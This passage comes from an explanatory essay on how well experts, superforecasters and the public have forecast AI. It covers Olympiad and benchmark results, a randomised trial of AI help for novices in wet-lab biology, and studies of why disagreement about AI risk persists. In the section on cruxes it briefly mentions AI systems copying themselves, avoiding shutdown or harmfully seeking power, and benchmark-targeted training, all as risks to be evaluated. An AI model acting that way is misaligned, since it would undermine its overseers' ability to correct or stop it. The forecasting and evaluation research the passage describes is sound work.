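AI did reach gold level, so the experts scored better than the superforecasters, and the coin-toss forecast of 50 per cent beat both. Forecasting 50 per cent for every surprising capability would still be unwise, because most of them don't arrive by the date in question and a 50 per cent forecast scores badly on those.

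The Brier and log scores treat near-certainty differently. A forecaster who had given gold a 0.02 per cent chance would have a Brier score of 0.9996, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.955. The same forecaster's log score would be 8.5, more than twice the superforecasters', and someone who had called the result impossible would have an infinite log score. The log score therefore better penalises people who dismiss a capability outright when they should only have called it unlikely.

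The Olympiad result alone says little about which group forecasts better, because the ranking depends on how many such unlikely capabilities arrive. If the groups had given these same probabilities to twenty capabilities and one had arrived, the superforecasters would have the better average Brier score (0.0482 compared with 0.0488), but the experts would be slightly ahead under the log rule (0.208 compared with 0.211). The experts would win under both rules if two of the twenty arrived, and the superforecasters would if none did.

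The result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' figure as under the superforecasters'. If you had assumed beforehand that one of the two figures was right, and given each an even chance, Bayes' rule would now put your confidence in the experts' figure at about 79 per cent. This again makes the result some evidence for the experts' figure, but far from decisive.

The same improvement in language models probably lay behind all four results in the experts' favour, so a forecaster who misjudged language models in 2022 may have made one mistake that affected all four forecasts. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the four ratios in the first table, and the results together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures. But if any world in which AI won Olympiad gold would also have had the high benchmark scores, the chance of all four results is the chance of gold,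 and the combined ratio is 3.7, the same as for gold alone. The true ratio is presumably somewhere between 3.7 and 65.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, despite the experts' advantage on AI, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

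The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts' forecasts may therefore have been more accurate because AI progressed quickly, rather than because the experts had better insight.

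The institute's comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. Participants had months to work on their answers and could discuss them with a team, so effort may explain part of the gap, along with skill or knowledge.

Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly, and simple methods do well on both. The result covers all the subjects together, so it doesn't show that people should have forecast AI by extending trends. But it gives people reason to doubt that their professional knowledge lets them improve on a trend line, especially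 in a field where they have never checked whether it does.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing which group of forecasters to rely on. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a difference more than five times the largest accuracy gap between groups. But it did not outperform trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change.

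In this tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The people who most feared a catastrophe by 2100 were neither consistently better nor consistently worse at short-term forecasting than those who feared it least. Accuracy on the resolved questions therefore gives little basis for deciding whom to believe about the distant future.

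### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI on some benchmarks, but underestimates can often be detected earlier than overestimates. Many LEAP questions ask for the best score that AI will have reached by a certain date, and the best score can only rise. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low at any time, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. The forecasts that events have already tested are therefore mostly underestimates, and would be even if the panel had overestimated AI just as often.

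One of these forecasts was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent after the survey closed, reaching the median expert forecast for 2030 almost five years early. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030.

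This was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 hard problems. A reader noted under the institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while a score of 14 per cent corresponds to about two. A model with a 14 per cent chance of solving each problem independently would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The chance of a lucky score is higher than that, because several companies test new models on these problems and the question counts the best result. The same reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, but had solved three between them. Collectively, AI systems had gone from solving three problems to solving five, which is a smaller step than from one to five.

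The time-horizon forecasts began to look too low even sooner. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median forecasts of the 80 per cent time horizon at the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR, which measures these time horizons, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

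Nearly nine-tenths of the growth that the median expert expected by December, measured in doublings from the starting figure of 1.5 hours, took place before the survey closed. Anthropic had built the model before METR published the measurement, so AI did not improve that much in three weeks. Panellists who answered in April were using an official baseline that was correct but lagged behind what the best systems could do. Anyone at Anthropic who had seen the model's results would have known that the baseline was out of date, whatever their views about the pace of progress.

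LEAP asked experts and the public to forecast AI scores in 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 75 per cent among experts and 50 per cent among the public, and 23 per cent of experts expected a score of at least 90 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 on a corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest tier. The same system would probably score above 75 per cent on the easier tiers, although language models sometimes fail at problems people find easier. If it does score above 75 per cent, both medians were already too low by 2026, and the public's was further off.

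The question about the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to judge. Experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Their median forecast was 60 per cent, but a quarter of them gave more than 81 per cent and another quarter gave less than 30. If AI does this by 2040, an expert who said 81 per cent will get a Brier score of 0.04, and one who said 30 per cent will get 0.49.

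In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven prize problems. In October the company published 722 more manuscripts by the same model, many with computer-checkable proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. It is too early to score anyone's forecast until independent mathematicians have confirmed that the Navier–Stokes result is correct and that it settles the prize problem.

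### Beginners in the laboratory

Forecasters made the opposite error about a randomised controlled trial (RCT) that tested people using AI. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). That raised the question of whether such a model could guide beginners through practical work they couldn't otherwise do.

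Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 randomly chosen participants could use the internet but not language models, while the other 77 could also use leading models from three companies. On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, five of the 76 without AI succeeded (6.6 per cent), compared with four of the 77 with it (5.2 per cent).

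The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of participants to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists.

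An error about the AI group can come from misjudging how well beginners do anyway or from misjudging how much AI adds. In the trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points below the other group's, so we can divide each median error into these two parts:

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Error for the AI group, in points | Part due to beginners' own ability | Part due to AI's effect |
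|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 34.8 | 23.4 | 11.4 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 21.8 | 5.4 | 16.4 |

Two-thirds of the virologists' error came from overestimating how many beginners would succeed with only the internet. They predicted that nearly a third would, perhaps because the work has become routine for them. The superforecasters predicted the trial much more accurately, but they overestimated the effect of AI by 9.4 points, nearly as much as the virologists, who overestimated it by 11.4. These figures are differences between medians, so they may not match what a typical individual expected.

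None of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave a p-value of 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the other, and comparing the superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. These were t-tests, which compare averages, so they don't directly test the medians that Parry and colleagues report. A few very high forecasts can make averages noisy while barely changing the medians.

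Parry and colleagues therefore used a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples at random from the forecasters who answered, to see how much the results depend on who took part. The three groups' medians were in the same order in more than 75 per cent of these samples. Parry and colleagues call the order robust, but that may be generous if it changes in nearly a quarter of the samples.

The ranking of individual forecasters is clearer evidence against the virologists. Parry and colleagues ranked everyone by accuracy on twelve questions about the trial, and the top fifteen were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologist making the top fifteen would be only about 1.5 per cent. This shouldn't count as a planned test, because someone who looks through results for a striking comparison can usually find one. The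 scoring also rewarded people for giving suitable ranges around their forecasts, which superforecasters practise and virologists don't.

### What the trial can and can't rule out

The trial has a large margin of error because only nine people completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that AI would multiply it by about 2, the virologists' by 1.3 and the whole sample's by 2.25. All three figures are inside the interval, so the trial has not shown that these forecasters were wrong about AI's relative effect, although it did not find the improvement they expected.

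The forecasts of how many people would succeed were less accurate. If four people out of 77 succeed, the underlying success rate is probably between about 2 and 13 per cent. The superforecasters' 16 per cent is above that range, and the forecasts of 27 and 40 per cent are far above it. Dropouts don't explain the gap. Hong and colleagues counted as failures 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, but even among the 64 in each group who attended nearly all of them, at most 6 per cent with AI and 8 per cent without it completed everything.

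After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues chose to combine the evidence from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the estimate is too uncertain to show which group of forecasters judged AI most accurately.

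Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most useful resource, but their opinions of AI changed in opposite directions. Between the second and eighth weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Because Hong and colleagues assigned access at random, different personalities or prior interest in AI are unlikely to explain the difference. Doing a difficult practical job with or without AI changed what people thought of it, at least for that job. This is some of the best evidence that a person's experience affects what they believe AI can do.

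### How forecasters responded to the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. They predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030, and most forecasters had lowered their forecasts.

The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6 to 7.5 per cent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Such close agreement is surprising, because chance alone could move the result much further and the newer models would be more capable. Forecasters seem to have started from the trial's 5.2 per cent and added a little. They had good reason to trust that figure more than their first guesses, but the trial used models available in the summer of 2025, so it can't show how much current ones would help.

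The institute also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The fifteen most accurate forecasters started somewhat lower, with a median of 0.18 per cent, which fell to 0.10 per cent. The initial difference was small compared with the spread of opinion, as the middle half of all forecasts in the first survey ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

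Small changes are consistent with how people thought the trial related to the risk. When they were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If a fivefold improvement would only about double the risk, finding no improvement shouldn't reduce it much. The estimates also became noticeably closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the result, so we can't tell which caused this.

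### Why the errors went in opposite directions

One possible explanation is that people underestimate AI on computer-based tests and overestimate it in physical work. The climate forecasts fit this too, since hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines are physical and both fell short of forecasts. The clearest comparison is within virology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, described earlier, the median respondent underestimated AI on a written test, while virologists expected far too much success in the laboratory.

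But besides being physical, the trial measured what beginners could do with a model's advice, whereas a benchmark measures what a model can do when researchers give it well-prepared questions. The beginners had to know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and carry out the right ones. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect information for one of the tasks, and that participants with AI first requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Even if all the work were on a computer, a model that scores very well on a test might be of little use to someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

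The main measure also required success at three tasks, and forecasters may not have multiplied the chances of success at each. If a beginner has the same, independent chance at each task, the median forecast of 27 per cent implies a 65 per cent chance at each, while the actual rate of 5.2 per cent implies only 37 per cent. Overestimating the chance at each task by a factor of less than two would therefore mean overestimating the chance of completing all three by a factor of five. Benchmarks normally give credit for each question separately, so errors don't compound in this way.

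The second possible explanation is that following AI closely helps people predict it, while knowing biology doesn't help them predict what beginners will do with AI. That would explain why specialists did better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks but worse on the trial. The Minerva episode supports the first half, since a single recent result made such a difference to the forecasts, and the virologists' large error about beginners without AI supports the second. But nobody recruited AI researchers to forecast the trial, and they might have expected even more of the models than the virologists did, having seen how well the models do on tests.

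Another possible explanation is that the superforecasters habitually gave lower numbers than the experts. They gave lower chances for the AI results in the 2022 tournament and lower success rates in the laboratory trial, so they were further from the truth when AI did well and closer when it did badly. Someone who knew nothing about AI or biology and always answered a little below the experts would have the same record. LEAP gives some evidence against this, because its superforecasters expected more than its experts from AI in software and drug discovery. Their software forecast, that AI has an even chance of handling eight-hour tasks by 2028, will be one of the first tests of whether they can also be right when they expect more than the experts.

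## Whether argument and new evidence bring observers together

Most forecasts about AI have not resolved yet, but people can change their minds before the outcomes are known. If people disagree only because they have different information, sharing it should bring them closer, but it may not if they also have different priors or weigh the evidence differently. Researchers have paid superforecasters and experts to argue with one another, and have asked them what evidence would change their minds.

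### Four months of paid argument

The 2022 tournament was partly a test of persuasion. Participants first made forecasts in private and then debated online in teams. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the organisers paid cash prizes to the winners. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gave each group's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

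| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but on Good's scale, the logarithm of the odds, it shrank by less than a fifth. All the narrowing came from the experts lowering their estimate. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, which moved them further from the experts' view. Karger said the experts may have found the arguments persuasive or reacted to news that people were paying more attention to AI safety. The change is statistically significant if we treat the forecasts as independent, but he gave this little weight and called persuasion "largely a wash" overall.

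These figures are about extinction, so they don't show whether argument changes people's views of what AI will be able to do. The tournament included questions about capabilities, but too few people gave both a first and a final answer to the short-term questions for the organisers to measure any change.

In their final answers, the groups disagreed less about capabilities than about extinction. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. Both groups also forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many expert fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

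Karger found much stronger disagreement about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25 per cent chance and superforecasters gave it 2 to 3 per cent. But according to Hadshar, only five experts had answered. When the organisers repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, 23 experts gave a median of 5 per cent and the superforecasters gave 3 per cent. The later survey offered no rewards for accuracy, and ChatGPT came out while it was running, but the experts' figure probably fell mainly because the group answering had changed, so the experts and superforecasters may never have been very far apart.

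The same survey can be used to estimate roughly how much of the disagreement about extinction came from disagreement about capabilities. The median superforecaster gave a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour or would change the economy as profoundly, and the median specialist gave 20 per cent. According to the organisers, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.38 to 1 per cent when they assumed that such AI would exist by 2070.

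Suppose one superforecaster held exactly these median views. To be consistent, this person must give extinction about a 0.29 per cent chance if such AI doesn't arrive by 2070. Adopting the specialists' 20 per cent chance of arrival would then raise the overall estimate from 0.38 to only 0.43 per cent (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.29), still far below the experts' 3 per cent. A group's medians may not match any one member's views, but the calculation suggests that the groups mainly disagreed about what highly capable AI would do.

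### Why so few people changed their minds

Some participants blamed the format. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one said that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes, and that feedback often arrived more than a week later, when the reasoning was no longer fresh. This person had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. A third wondered whether being on a team had made people stubborn.

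Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who had met no machine-learning specialists in the tournament, thought that people had spread their efforts too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He had one success, with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work on the subject, this person began to think the problem might be solvable. Disagreement should shrink in this way if missing information causes it, although McCluskey suspected that the same person had other doubts that never came up.

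Karger noticed a similar contrast in the debates he read. People sometimes revised a forecast when a teammate pointed out a fact they had overlooked. Other exchanges were unproductive, such as when an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks and a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion. The superforecaster's objection was reasonable, because an estimate given without reasons is useful only to someone who already trusts the person who made it.

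Some of what people know is also hard to put into words. McCluskey had the impression that the most general AI systems had gone from covering less than 1 per cent of human cognition to around 10 per cent in a decade, but he couldn't turn this into evidence that would convince anyone else. He had followed the field for years and his opponents hadn't, so he may have had better information he couldn't share. But he may also have been wrong, and his opponents couldn't check.

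In their published paper, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation. They would find the lack of movement puzzling if participants had updated by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

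This evidence fits their explanation but also a more innocent one. Two people can agree about the next few years because they extend the same trends, yet disagree about the next eighty because they hold different theories of what happens when AI surpasses humans. As Karger said in the interview, the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Worried people could also overestimate how worried others are because they spend time mostly with people who share their worry.

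Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. According to a comment under the announcement, 51 per cent of the experts left before the end, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Karger thought those who left would probably not have changed their minds much if they had stayed.

### Eight weeks on one subject

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study that addressed several of these objections. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to the institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants spent eight weeks on AI alone, reading background material, discussing it online and talking on video calls.

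Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so the gap between the sides doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and experts usually are.

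Both sides estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

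Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap remained, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Lack of time probably doesn't explain it either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and Karger saw no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

The two sides agreed that by 2100 AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave this a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. Some sceptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

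They disagreed about how soon such AI would matter. When the organisers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answers were 2045 and 2450. The wording may account for some of this 405-year gap. One reader asked whether the description covered a world in which people simply followed the advice of AI systems that represented their interests. Two participants who pictured the same future could have answered that question differently.

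The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. Several sceptics considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A reader could wrongly infer from the label "sceptic" that this person thought the danger too implausible to prepare for.

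### Evidence that would change their minds

The organisers also asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. The concerned participants would worry less if several more years of progress passed without one.

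The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of participants, one from each side, the answer to even this question would reduce the gap by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Other popular topics, including the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many capabilities, were even weaker cruxes.

The example of Ruth and Omar helps to explain why strong cruxes are hard to find. Suppose they are waiting for the result of one of the business tests described earlier, on which a high score is five times as likely if the capability is coming. Ruth, at 1 per cent, thinks there is about a 10 per cent chance of a high score, and Omar, at 20 per cent, thinks there is an 18 per cent chance:

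| | Ruth | Omar | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| After a high score | 4.8% | 55.6% | 50.7 |
| After a low score | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.6 |

If Omar weights the last two gaps by his own estimate of the chance of a high score, he expects a gap of 18.7 points. Ruth, using her estimate, expects 15.7. Each expects their own credence to stay the same on average, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. So each expects the gap to shrink only because they expect the other to move closer. If they had agreed about the chance of a high score, neither would have expected the gap to shrink.

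A strong crux must therefore be something the two sides disagree about now and at least one of them would treat as important evidence. Few near-term questions about AI meet the first condition. When the tournament's organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups' short-term forecasts were very similar. This would also explain why capabilities made weak cruxes. If both sides expect about the same progress by 2030, seeing that progress gives neither side a reason to move towards the other.

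A question could still matter a lot to one person. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent. That estimate falls to 6.2 per cent if an event with a 20 per cent chance happens, and rises to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. But the two sides mostly cared about different questions, so evidence that persuaded one side might not persuade the other. The concerned participants ranked questions about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) highest, while the sceptics' top questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had harmfully sought power.

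These calculations cover one question at a time. But most of the questions will have resolved by 2030, and several results that support the same view could change people's minds more than any single result. The organisers couldn't ask about every combination, because thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible sets of answers. People may also be wrong about how they will react to evidence they haven't seen.

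One of the more informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, but the institute thinks it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of view as a sign of surprising new information. Aumann's theorem relies on the same reasoning, but these participants apply it mainly to people who already agree with them.

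The study measured beliefs about catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about judgements of capability. Although nobody tested this, two people who spent eight weeks discussing whether AI will be able to run a company by 2030 might agree at the end, because they would have more relevant facts to share and could expect the question to be settled by that date.

### Where each side starts

The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The tournament's teams recorded similar reasoning about capabilities. According to Hadshar, those who expected advanced AI late took "the long view" that people have been working on the idea for about 75 years and many have made optimistic predictions that overlooked the difficulties. Some also thought that enlarging present systems would not be enough and that researchers would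 first need a fundamental breakthrough.

The concerned participants compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species. They argued that humans drove many large mammals to extinction on most continents, so people should expect to be in danger once AI is much more capable than they are. In the tournament, forecasters who expected advanced AI early pointed to language models from the previous year or two and to milestones AI had reached sooner than experts predicted.

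Both sides chose reasonable reference classes, and both classes have weaknesses. The 75 years of disappointment include only a few years of systems like today's. The many extinct mammals are not independent cases, because humans were responsible for all of them. Humans also evolved to compete for food and land, which AI systems did not.

The sides also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. If an argument for catastrophe has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, its conclusion has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). A sceptic may add that the argument probably overlooks ways to avert the danger. A concerned participant can reply that other routes lead to the same outcome. With two independent routes, each with a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 55 per cent. Both calculations are correct,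 so the disagreement is about how many obstacles and routes each side has missed, which is difficult to settle by listing more of them.

The disagreement may reflect general attitudes that have little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Karger would like to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If those who worry about AI also think the world narrowly escaped, the disagreement may partly be about how fragile civilisation is.

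Personality might matter too. The organisers noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which suggested that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. With 22 people this is little more than speculation, and the sceptics may have seemed more diligent because most of them were superforecasters, who are used to this sort of work.

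### Agreement about acceleration, but not its effects

A later pilot survey gives more direct evidence about capabilities. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed once AI could do AI research. They measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, it quadruples if developers use twice as much computing power and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same performance. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

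They then answered again on the assumption that AI would outdo human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month:

| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| Assuming AI outdoes humans at month-long research | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 |

Under this assumption, the gap shrank by nearly four-fifths, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. This suggests that the groups had disagreed about whether AI would reach that level in time. A superforecaster who held both median views could give such AI at most a 44 per cent chance, since a higher chance would alone make acceleration more than 8 per cent likely. An expert who held both median views either already expected such AI or thought it would make little difference.

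This is consistent with the finding that the best crux would close only 5 per cent of a gap. That figure averages over the cases where the evidence arrives and where it doesn't, while the METR figure covers only the case where it does. If AI failed to reach this level, the superforecasters would presumably lower their 8 per cent, and the gap might grow.

Some impressive results would not have this effect. Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027. One participant also thought developers would end up training their systems for the test, perhaps unintentionally, so a high score might not carry over to other work. Ruth ignored high scores for a similar reason when she suspected a leak. The groups also remained divided when they assumed that a panel of experts agreed that AI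 could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the expert group considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 per cent, and the experts' were all above 18 per cent. When they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, but the gap didn't close. When two groups start so far apart, similar reactions can widen the gap in percentage points, as happened with Ruth and Omar.

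The groups may also have imagined different scenarios. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this. METR warns that the experts were not representative of the field and that some medians are fragile, because individuals' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. In a group of eight, one changed answer can noticeably shift the median.

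### Nine months of new evidence

A definite result can bring forecasts together within months, as it did when forecasters learned the outcome of the trial with novices. General news about AI is harder to interpret. Its effect can be studied in LEAP, because the panel answered one question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panellists gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

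Unlike most of the surveys of AI researchers, this comparison follows the same individuals. It includes 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Here is the average level that each group expected:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. This time the superforecasters moved more than the experts, although the experts were not paid to persuade them. But both groups moved away from the public, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Members of the public may have seen less of the new evidence or found it less impressive.

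The changes in which level people thought most likely were easier to see. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38 per cent in 2025 to 53 per cent in 2026. The superforecasters' most common choice went from level 7 to level 8.

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved up and 11 per cent moved down by more than a level. Some of those who moved down may have been disappointed by AI in the meantime. Others may have had no firm opinion and given a different number the second time. A researcher could estimate how much of the movement came from people without firm opinions by repeating the question after a week in which little happened.

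The question is about AI's importance to society, so a panellist who saw companies adopting AI faster could raise their answer without changing their view of what AI can do. The averages also rely on the convention that the step from credit cards to electricity is equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans.

One upward revision doesn't mean the earlier forecasts were careless, because new evidence can move even a careful forecast up or down. But people who update well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next. If the same panellists keep raising their answers in survey after survey, they should have raised them further the first time.
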